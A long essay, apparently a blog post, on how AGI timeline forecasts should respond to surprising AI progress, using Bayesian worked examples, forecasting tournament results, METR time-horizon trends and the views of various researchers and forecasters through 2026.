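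One reader wondered whether Mowshowitz was accusing Yudkowsky of this mistake, and agreed that expecting climate scientists to forecast the weather would be a mistake. The commenter who proposed the analogy didn't say which slow and steady quantity in AI corresponds to the earth's tilt.

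## How far a surprise should move a forecast

A small worked example helps to judge the commenter's criticisms of insensitive models. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from data about AI.

A surprise here means an AI result next year that clearly beats most researchers' forecasts. A forecaster wants to know how much a surprise should raise the probability of AGI within 20 years, and takes two models seriously. Under the insensitive model, the chance of a surprise is 30%, and the chance of AGI within 20 years is 20% whether or not a surprise occurs. Under the sensitive model, there is a 30% chance that AI progress is fast, and otherwise it is slow. If progress is fast, the chance of a surprise is 80% and the chance of AGI within 20 years is 70%. If progress is slow, both chances are 10%.

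Under the sensitive model, the probability of a surprise is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%, and the probability of AGI is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 28%. If the surprise comes, the probability of fast progress rises from 30% to 0.24 / 0.31, or 77%, and the probability of AGI doubles to 56%. After a year without a surprise, the probability of AGI falls from 28% to 15%.

The forecaster gives each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and averages the two.

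| Starting weight on the insensitive model | AGI before | AGI after a surprise | AGI after no surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 39% | 18% |
| 0.05 | 28% | 55% | 15% |

The surprise barely changes the weights on the two models. Its probability was 0.30 under the insensitive model and 0.31 under the other, so it provides about a twentieth of a bit of evidence between them, and a weight of 0.5 on the insensitive model becomes 0.49. The weight the forecaster started with therefore determines whether the forecast moves by 3 percentage points or by 27.

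So the commenter was right to ask where that weight comes from. A forecaster who starts at 0.9 and barely reacts to a surprise has updated correctly, but can't use the surprise to defend the 0.9. The same applies to a forecaster who starts at 0.05, because that gives the sensitive model a weight of 0.95, which also needs a reason.

Two people can also disagree more after seeing the same result. The forecasters in the top and bottom rows start 7 points apart and end 31 points apart, although both followed Bayes' rule.

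### Five surprises in a row

Now suppose there are five surprises, and that they are independent once we know whether progress is fast or slow. The forecaster starts by giving fast and slow progress equal weight.

| Surprises so far | Weight on the insensitive model | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.49 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 62% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 69% |

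Unlike the first surprise, the second is evidence for the sensitive model over the insensitive one. Under the sensitive model, one surprise makes fast progress likely, so the chance of another is 64%, while under the insensitive model it is still 30%. Five surprises together are about 40 times as probable under the sensitive model as under the insensitive one.

By then the starting weights matter much less. The forecaster who began with 0.9 on the insensitive model reaches 61%, and the one who began with 0.05 reaches 70%.

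The insensitive model loses weight here because it gave surprises a low probability, but an insensitive model could give them a high one. If it had given each surprise an 80% chance, five in a row would have raised its weight from 0.5 to 0.77, and the probability of AGI would be only 32%. But five results without a surprise would have cut that version's weight to less than 0.1%.

A harder case is an insensitive model that assigns the same probabilities as the sensitive model to fast and slow progress on AI tasks, but puts the chance of AGI at 20% either way. This is close to one of the possibilities Mowshowitz listed, in which machine learning keeps mastering practical tasks while AGI depends on a different type of thought. Every run of surprises is equally probable under both models, so the weights stay at 0.5 however many occur. After five surprises, the forecast is 45%, halfway between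 the insensitive model's 20% and the sensitive model's 70%. To choose between the models, the forecaster needs some other kind of evidence about whether skill at such tasks leads to AGI.

### Counting real surprises

AI has recently produced a run of results that most forecasters thought unlikely. A 2022 tournament collected predictions from 169 people, some experts in the relevant field and others superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their predictions with what happened.

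| AI outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply each group's probabilities together. The product is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, a likelihood ratio of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view. But all four outcomes depend on progress in language models, and anyone who had foreseen that progress would have expected all of them. If they share a single cause, the ratio could be as low as about 4 to 1, which is the ratio for the Olympiad alone.

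The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. This makes it less likely that they were just pessimistic about technology in general, and more likely that they had misjudged something about AI in particular.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with known answers and their beliefs about long-term risks. This is only weak evidence that short-term surprises should count for little, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the long-term beliefs were about catastrophes rather than dates.

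A later run of surprises shows how several misses can come from one mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts that Todd and others had made over the previous 18 months. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

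Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its old rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. Progress stayed fast. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, at low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and says his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Once a forecaster has accepted the faster trend, another result on that trend isn't a surprise, and treating it as one would count the same evidence twice.

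A fair count also includes the unsurprising results. Of the five formal forecasts Todd scored, three were within the range he had given. He had also correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment by now. In the worked example, three surprises raise the probability of AGI from 24% to 62%. If the forecaster had checked five results and two were unsurprising, the correct figure is 35%. A forecaster who counts only the surprises will expect AGI much sooner than the evidence supports.

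### Never updating, and updating only on failures

A model whose timeline doesn't change after either successes or failures is coherent, though the commenter called such a model unscientific. If it gives a probability of 20% after a surprise and 20% after no surprise, the average is 20%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

The model is also falsifiable, at least in the first version above. That version made a definite prediction about how often surprises would happen, and five in a row reduced its weight to 2%. The commenter's comparison with predicting "heads or tails" therefore doesn't fit it. Other models on Mowshowitz's list can be checked against other kinds of evidence. For instance, figures for research budgets are evidence for or against a model in which AGI's date depends on how fast those budgets grow. The charge of unfalsifiability is fairer against the model that copies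 its rival's predictions, because no near-term AI result can distinguish the two.

Never updating is a worse problem in a person than in a model. In the worked example, the forecast moves whenever the sensitive model has any weight. A person whose forecast never moves must therefore have given every sensitive model a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise.

Critics are right to object to updating only on failures. A forecaster with equal weights who lowers the probability of AGI from 24% to 18% after a quiet year has to raise it to 39% after a surprise. Making only the downward update breaks the rule, whatever the forecaster believes about AI.

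But the two changes can differ in size, as in the case of the doctor and the antibiotic. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance and is 95% sure that AI will pass a certain test this year. If passing would raise the 30% to 31%, failing would have to lower it to 11%. A critic who saw a careful forecaster barely react to several successes and then react strongly to a failure might accuse them of ignoring good news. To judge whether the accusation is fair, the critic would need to know how likely the forecaster had thought the successes were.

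People who expect AI to be dangerous can make the same mistake in the other direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith recalls hearing one such person say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. But anyone who would worry more after seeing certain evidence has to worry less when that evidence doesn't appear.

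### Impressive results and unexpected ones

How far an achievement should move an AGI forecast depends on how many times more probable it is if progress is fast than if progress is slow. The commenter also wanted a model to bring AGI nearer in proportion to how awesome an achievement is, but awesomeness doesn't measure that ratio. In the worked example, the surprise matters because it is eight times as probable if progress is fast as if it is slow. A result that was 95% likely in both cases would leave the forecast unchanged, however astonishing it might look to someone from ten years ago.

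There is also a limit on how far any result can move a forecast. Since P(H) can't be less than P(H|E)P(E), the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is at most

P(H) / P(E)

A result that the forecaster thought 50% likely can at most double the probability of AGI by a given date, and one thought 10% likely can multiply it by at most ten. More generally, Carlsmith says that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will ever grow x-fold. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. To be consistent, they should have thought it at most 10% likely that they would ever raise their estimate to 10%.

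Carlsmith applies the same arithmetic to the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He imagines a sceptic who tries GPT-6, then years away, and suddenly feels that the danger might be 1% rather than one in five million. If GPT-6 is roughly as good as the sceptic expected, the estimate shouldn't jump like that, so either the old figure was too low or the new one is too high.

He had caught himself in a similar inconsistency. He had once estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that, if such AI arrived, he would put the risk at only about 8%. When he pictured himself facing machines that outdid people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he decided that 5% was too low.

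Forecasters can check a timeline in the same way, by imagining that a particular result has happened and asking what they would then believe. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and earlier events that would help predict it. Writing down in advance how a result would change a forecast makes it harder to decide afterwards that the result was never important.

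Events that would change people's minds much are hard to find. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Progress in many AI capabilities was not among the strong candidates. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The result is therefore more relevant to forecasts of danger than to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

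Some forecasters who predict dates do compare results with what they had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for AI to reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Progress was fast compared with earlier years, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But GPT-5's result was still evidence against the very fast scenario, because an eight-hour horizon would have been much more likely in that scenario.

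The AI Futures Project, a group that regularly publishes timelines, gives an example of a sensitive model in use. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines automated coding as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. One reason for the change was that time horizons seemed to be doubling about every 4 months, rather than the 5.5 he had previously estimated. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one.

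The doubling time is easy to compare with METR's data, but the cut from three years to one is harder to assess. It is justified if Opus 4.6 was more useful than he would have expected from a model with its time horizon, but not just because the model impressed him.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their group's timelines had hardly changed in August, even though AI had kept improving. The timelines changed a great deal in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this degree of AI-driven acceleration "very unexpected". Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had until then given even odds that AI able to replace the best human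 AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. Whether or not the new forecast is right, the sizes of the two changes fit how unexpected the group found the evidence each time.

### Whether the task was easier than it looked

The commenter's remaining objection was that "the task was easier than we thought" can explain away any achievement. It is a legitimate explanation for a single success. In the worked example, the 10% chance of a surprise under slow progress can represent the chance that researchers had misjudged how hard a task was. For someone who relies entirely on the sensitive model, the probability of that explanation falls from 23% after one surprise to 3.5% after two and about 0.5% after three, because each new surprise requires another misjudgement.

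The explanation that a task was easy gets weaker each time someone uses it, unless the same feature made all the tasks easy. The feature Mowshowitz had in mind in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* was that Go and poker are both contests with exact rules and compact positions. If that made them easy, AI's win at the second game adds little evidence beyond its win at the first. AI should also go on to win at similar games while other tasks stay hard. Exam questions and long reading passages aren't contests against an opponent, so AI's later success on MMLU and QuALITY needs a different explanation.

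Todd similarly thought that in mathematics, AI might do well at hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, long before it had original insights. He gave only a 7% chance that it would solve a major unsolved problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for that was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In 2025 it was reasonable to dismiss the FrontierMath scores on the grounds that such problems were easier than research, but these later results contradicted that argument.

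Saying that tasks were easy doesn't always justify keeping a distant date for AGI, either. If one task after another proves easier than people believed, the tasks that remain before AGI may be easier too. To keep the date where it was, a forecaster has to argue that the remaining tasks are different in kind from those AI has already done.

A task can also seem easy only after AI has done it, and that feeling isn't evidence about how hard the task was. Mowshowitz remarked that whatever AI learns to do stops counting as AI. Carlsmith suggests one reason. People picture a feat like winning the Mathematical Olympiad as belonging to a strange future world, but when it happens they are in the same flat and their back still hurts, so the feat seems too ordinary to be what they had in mind. He allows that some achievements, such as beating people at chess, did turn out to mean less than expected.

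### A wait that never gets shorter

The reader who compared AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 described a perfectly insensitive process, because the die has no memory and the expected wait never shortens. Rolling a 90-sided die once a year until it shows a 1 would give about the same 20% chance within 20 years as the insensitive model gives for AGI.

Someone who forecasts this way will keep saying that AGI is equally far off, so the expected date will slip by a year each year. This is correct for a die, because past rolls don't change the odds of the next one, though it looks like stubbornness or a failure to learn from being wrong.

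This reasoning depends on knowing how many sides the die has. Suppose it is equally likely to have 20 sides or 100, so the expected wait for a 1 is 60 rolls. After 20 rolls without a 1, the probability that it has 20 sides falls from 50% to about 30%, and the expected wait rises to about 76 more rolls. A clue that the die has few sides would shorten the expected wait instead, and the rolls would be worth watching again. Forecasters can't learn the yearly chance of AGI by counting faces, as they could with a die, so they have to ask whether surprising progress is a clue to it.

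## Reasons for and against tying AGI's date to recent progress

Chess is the best historical evidence for insensitive models. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, anyone who expected general intelligence within ten years was wrong, and people who barely changed their forecasts did well. Go is less clear. AGI didn't immediately follow AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo learned the game with neural networks, and AI built on neural networks now writes software and proves theorems.

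Two board games are too few to support a general rule, though. Chess turned out to be weak evidence about AGI because the program that won could do almost nothing else. To dismiss later achievements in the same way, a forecaster needs a reason to think they lack something essential, and several people have tried to say what that is.

### What might be missing

The Sarah whom the commenter on Mowshowitz's post accused of missing the point is probably Sarah Constantin. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (February 2017), she argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had no way to form concepts. She contrasted concepts with percepts, which are clusters of similar data points. A program can learn to group 64-by-64-pixel images that look like a man, but that grouping may not carry over to 128-by-128-pixel images, whereas a person's idea of a man applies to both.

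People use concepts to reason with general statements such as "all men are mortal". Constantin thought nobody knew how to attach probabilities to such statements coherently. She regarded neural networks as simplified probability models, so she doubted they could do what the fuller models couldn't. She also didn't expect concepts to emerge by accident from enough computing power because, by analogy, bigger drug-screening programmes hadn't reliably produced better drugs.

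She predicted that if human-level AI arrived within a century or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough and not just from larger versions of existing systems. She had already taken chess, Go and image recognition into account, so another success of that kind would not have changed her prediction.

One reader objected that she had little tangible evidence that networks don't learn concepts. Her argument is much weaker now, because AI has solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, where proofs are full of "for all" and "there exists", without anyone first working out how concepts work. Her conclusion could still be right, because AI didn't get this far by scaling alone. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared later in 2017, and AI may need another advance at least as large.

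Tsvi Benson-Tilsen claims more broadly in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that AGI requires a set of significant ideas about intelligence, and that people probably don't have all of them yet. His examples of such ideas include probability distributions and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. New ideas depend on a small number of original thinkers and often have to be found in sequence, so buying more computers doesn't speed this up much. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075, though he called these numbers little better than guesses.

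He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a fixed number of events to happen if they arrive at random at a steady average rate. Suppose a significant idea arrives every five years on average. The chance of having all the missing ideas within twelve years is 69% if two are missing and 10% if five are. Benson-Tilsen admits that he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needs, and the forecast depends heavily on that.

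His evidence that something is missing comes from how language models behave. They need far more data than a person to learn the same thing, and he thinks their concepts stay fixed where a person's would grow to fit a new context. We can infer that a person who talks fluently about a branch of mathematics understands it, but he thinks this inference fails for language models because their training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. He also thinks people make only half of the right update when they see impressive behaviour. They infer that the system is more general than they expected, but not that the behaviour required less general intelligence than they expected. Mowshowitz had drawn a similar lesson from Go.

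People often tell him that nothing now blocks AGI, and he answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing is stopping it. Others say that AI needs only one more ingredient, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. He replies that the first useful version of an ingredient is usually much weaker than the one people have in mind. For example, a program that plays a game against copies of itself gets only a little of what children get from play.

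Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thought in June 2025 that AI was held back in particular by language models' inability to retain what they learn after a session ends. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending perhaps a hundred hours on AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. His human editors, by contrast, had become very good by noticing small things and remembering them. He compared working with a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing the next student written notes.

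This missing ability is continual learning. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032, and even odds that it would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. He thought AGI would come either this decade or probably much later, because the computing power used to train the best systems was growing more than fourfold a year and he didn't think that could continue past 2030. Once that growth slowed, he expected the chance of AGI in any given year to drop.

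His argument was easier to test than Constantin's or Benson-Tilsen's. He expected companies to release a poor version of continual learning well before a good one, which would give him plenty of warning. A higher exam score wouldn't have changed his mind much, but a clumsy product that learned on the job would have.

These arguments supply some of the evidence that the commenter demanded in 2017. Language models didn't retain what they were taught and needed huge amounts of data, and weaknesses that anyone can check are a good reason to take a candidate model seriously. But they are much better evidence that something is missing than that supplying it will take decades. Patel and Benson-Tilsen saw similar weaknesses, yet their median dates for AGI were 43 years apart.

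### How Patel changed his mind

Several people who accepted much of Patel's diagnosis rejected the date. One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, replied that AI would soon speed up AI research, so an advance that seemed likely to come in 2032 would come by the end of 2028. Greenblatt replied that AI could learn from its successes and failures much as people do. He said it was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each example, but was improving at both. He expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. A post on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, predicted that models able to take in more text and use more computing power would eventually seem to learn continually.

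Patel (2025) wasn't persuaded at first. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He pointed out that companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments where models could learn to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this approach would have no future if AI that learned like a person were close.

Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also cited evidence from inside the companies, including METR's report on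 Anthropic and Anthropic's own figure that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The philosopher Toby Ord cautioned that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also thought the limitation mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a good new concept is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want whatever makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure.

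Patel still believes that the models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. But he no longer assumes that people would have to supply the missing ability at their own pace.

In the Erlang example, if five ideas are missing and one is found every five years on average, the chance of finding them all within twelve years is 10%. If AI doubles that rate, the chance is 52%. Benson-Tilsen would probably deny that AI can double it, because he thinks adding workers hardly speeds up the discovery of ideas that have to come in sequence. The disagreement is therefore now about how quickly language models can help find the missing ideas, rather than about what the models lack.

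### Barriers that fell and barriers that didn't

The two tasks that the panellists named in 2017 have had very different outcomes. Language models passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, probably a little after the two years had run out. So the prediction that they wouldn't do this within two years was probably correct, but only narrowly.

Emptying a dishwasher has remained difficult for robots for much longer. Robot makers have filmed robots doing it, but a film doesn't show how often the robot breaks a plate. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind predicted that by the following year AI would be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He evidently doesn't think it can do so reliably now.

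AI solved a Millennium Prize problem before it could reliably handle plates. Hardly anyone in 2017 would have guessed that order, which supports Mowshowitz's view that an unexpected success often shows which tasks are easy. It also fits Benson-Tilsen's picture of AI that far exceeds people on some tasks and barely starts on others.

However, AI can now do many of the tasks that sceptics chose as barriers. When GPT-2 appeared in 2019, critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that it couldn't reason or show common sense. Its successors overcame many of these limitations within a few years, and LeCun has since said that he expects AGI in "several years". These successes came from applying one family of methods to more and more tasks, whereas Deep Blue's method was confined to chess. It is hard to explain such a run of successes as separate misjudgements about difficulty.

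Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies expecting recent progress to continue. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he debated this with Abram Demski, who put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%. Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level, since successive models had gone from writing like schoolchildren to writing like graduates. Benson-Tilsen replied that the models learned from text written by people, so their progress might well stop there, and Demski conceded the point.

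Demski then gave a better argument, which was that AI companies had changed their methods twice when they needed to, and each change had raised the limit on what training could achieve. A model that only imitates text can do no better than the people who wrote it. From 2022, companies also trained models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can recognise a better answer than they could write. From 2024, they trained models on problems with answers that a computer can check, which removes the need for a human judge. Researchers who fail to fix a weakness can try again, even if sceptics keep finding new ones.

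Two changes of method in four years are evidence that companies can adapt, but not that the next obstacle will be as easy to overcome. Demski also agreed with Benson-Tilsen that the models of the time did badly on novel tasks. He had found that they explained category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, like a good textbook but made basic mistakes on questions unlike those in textbooks. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so that evidence is out of date. The two also agreed that models had the weakness of needing more data than people do. Demski thought this was fixable, because researchers in a contest called the BabyLM Challenge had matched GPT-2 using about as much text as a person learns language from.

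AI still fails at some tasks, including Patel's video editing and Erdil's laundry. Those failures are evidence for insensitive models in the same way that the proofs are evidence against them.

### How soon a new method could arrive

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI might not be far off even if today's methods can't produce it. He asks how big an advance AGI would need, then estimates the wait from how long ago the last advance of that size happened. By his count, modern deep learning dates from 2010 and the transformer from 2017.

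He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which assumes that a wait will probably last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, if the last such advance came t years ago, the chance that the next comes within s years is

s / (s + t)

For an advance as big as the transformer, t is nine years, so there is a 25% chance of another within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For one as big as deep learning, t is sixteen years, so there is a 25% chance within about five. Alexander thinks the true waits are shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously. He also expects companies to use a new method quickly, since they already have the computers. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to scale up.

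The argument works against anyone who infers "AGI is decades away" directly from "AGI needs a new method". It is weaker as a forecast, because the rule uses almost no information about AI. The formula that gives a 25% chance of an advance of a certain size within three years also gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 81 years. That advance also might not be the one AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it would be enough, the 25% falls to about 12%.

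The history of other technologies is a further reason for caution. *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about the possibility of a much more powerful kind of AI, concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that people could have made many years earlier. It lists a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases.

### What the forecasting record shows

In his October 2026 review of recent AI forecasts, Todd scored himself and several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's reckoning, when a company head promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen would have worked well.

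The errors went beyond the mathematics and programming tests on which Todd himself had guessed too low.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
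| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd's prediction of a six-hour time horizon was more accurate. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic. He reports that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which many people had considered extreme. That makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, though slightly too fast.

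Cotra had to revise a forecast within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, it would reach just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for some acceleration and forecast 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

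At the old rate of doubling about every seven months, 12 hours in February would become about 32 by December. But the 95% interval went down to 5.3 hours, which would become only 14, so the measurement alone couldn't show that her forecast was too low. Her other evidence was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours, and that AI agents had written a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. By March she guessed over 100 hours for the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure that.

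In August 2025, Greenblatt concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely because progress had fallen short of his expectations. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, but there had been no very large jump. He also suspected that the year's faster growth in time horizons came from a one-time gain with OpenAI's o3 model, and that growth had since slowed to nearly its old rate. Progress sped up again in 2026, but that doesn't make his revision a mistake, given what he had expected.

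*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a later post from Redwood Research, where he works, complicates the use of a single time horizon. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years to decades at a 50% success rate but only hours or days at a 90% success rate.

### From faster progress to a date

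The record supports the claim that people underestimated near-term progress. Many writers also claim that we can infer from this progress when AGI will arrive, but that needs a further premise about how much progress AGI requires. The table shows how much the arrival date depends on that premise. It starts from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and gives the date when the horizon would reach each of two possible thresholds for AGI.

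| Horizon needed for AGI | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

These dates span five years, even though they all rest on the same measurement. The threshold accounts for more of the spread than the speed does. Benson-Tilsen would reject the whole table, since he doubts that success at tasks like METR's, however long, would amount to AGI.

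Cotra gives an argument for a low threshold. Most projects that take years are made up of many smaller tasks, so AI that can do 80 hours of work might be able to run a project of any size, with some copies managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project also rely on a shared, unwritten sense of the whole. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. But she expects the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

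One can accept all the recent progress and still reject an early date for AGI. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models across many chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier but not to dramatically change the nature of the models.

Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. They have seen the same results and disagree mainly about whether AI that speeds up AI research would set off a long acceleration using existing computers.

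In 2017, Mowshowitz defended people's right to hold insensitive models, but he now expects AGI much sooner than most of those models would suggest. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), he wrote that anyone who gives superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance is making a clear mistake. He put the chance that AI could take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did. He also complained that forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report should have made much of that change months earlier. If he is right, some of the sudden change in forecasts that autumn reflected old evidence that people had ignored.

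### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks most people should stop trying to choose between early and late dates. Earlier in 2026 he argued for broad timelines, which spread probability over a wide range of years. His first reason is that well-informed people from several fields still disagree. Anyone confident in a narrow range has to assume they see the matter more clearly than equally capable people who disagree, and on average that assumption will be wrong about half the time.

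His other reason is that the experts' own forecasts are broader than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon. At the time, he thought AI was most likely to match top experts at virtually all mental work in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord remarked that a policymaker who heard only "four years" would badly misunderstand this forecast.

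Ord forecast when AI would both be able to take over the world if its aims were wrong and be doubling the pace of science and technology. His median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years after the forecast.

Ord didn't think that uncertainty lets people believe whatever they like. If there is a 20% chance that a volcano will erupt next year, the mayor of the town beside it can't plan as if it won't. But people shouldn't all plan only for the earliest dates either. He thought a book takes about five years to have much influence, and he saw about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive first. The book would still have 80% of the value it would otherwise have. One reader replied that most people should concentrate on early arrival anyway, because it is more dangerous and the work would still be useful if AI came later.

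The disagreement among experts supports Ord's conclusion less than it seems to, because the experts read and influence one another. Demski admitted that his own median had varied between a few years and several decades depending on whom he had talked to last. Still, a narrow forecast needs evidence that rules out the other years, and the table of horizons suggests that recent progress doesn't yet provide it.

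Broad timelines aren't a reason to ignore new results. Ord noted that "long" timelines used to mean more than thirty years and now often mean ten or twenty. Erdil, whom Ord cited as a late forecaster, had a median of 2045 for the automation of remote work, and by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040.

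## The same demand applied to forecasts of early AGI

The commenter on Mowshowitz's 2017 post asked for evidence only from people who expected AGI late. A forecast of early AGI can depend just as heavily on a poorly supported model. The best-documented case is the first timelines model behind *AI 2027*, because the forecasters published their code and a critic worked through it in detail.

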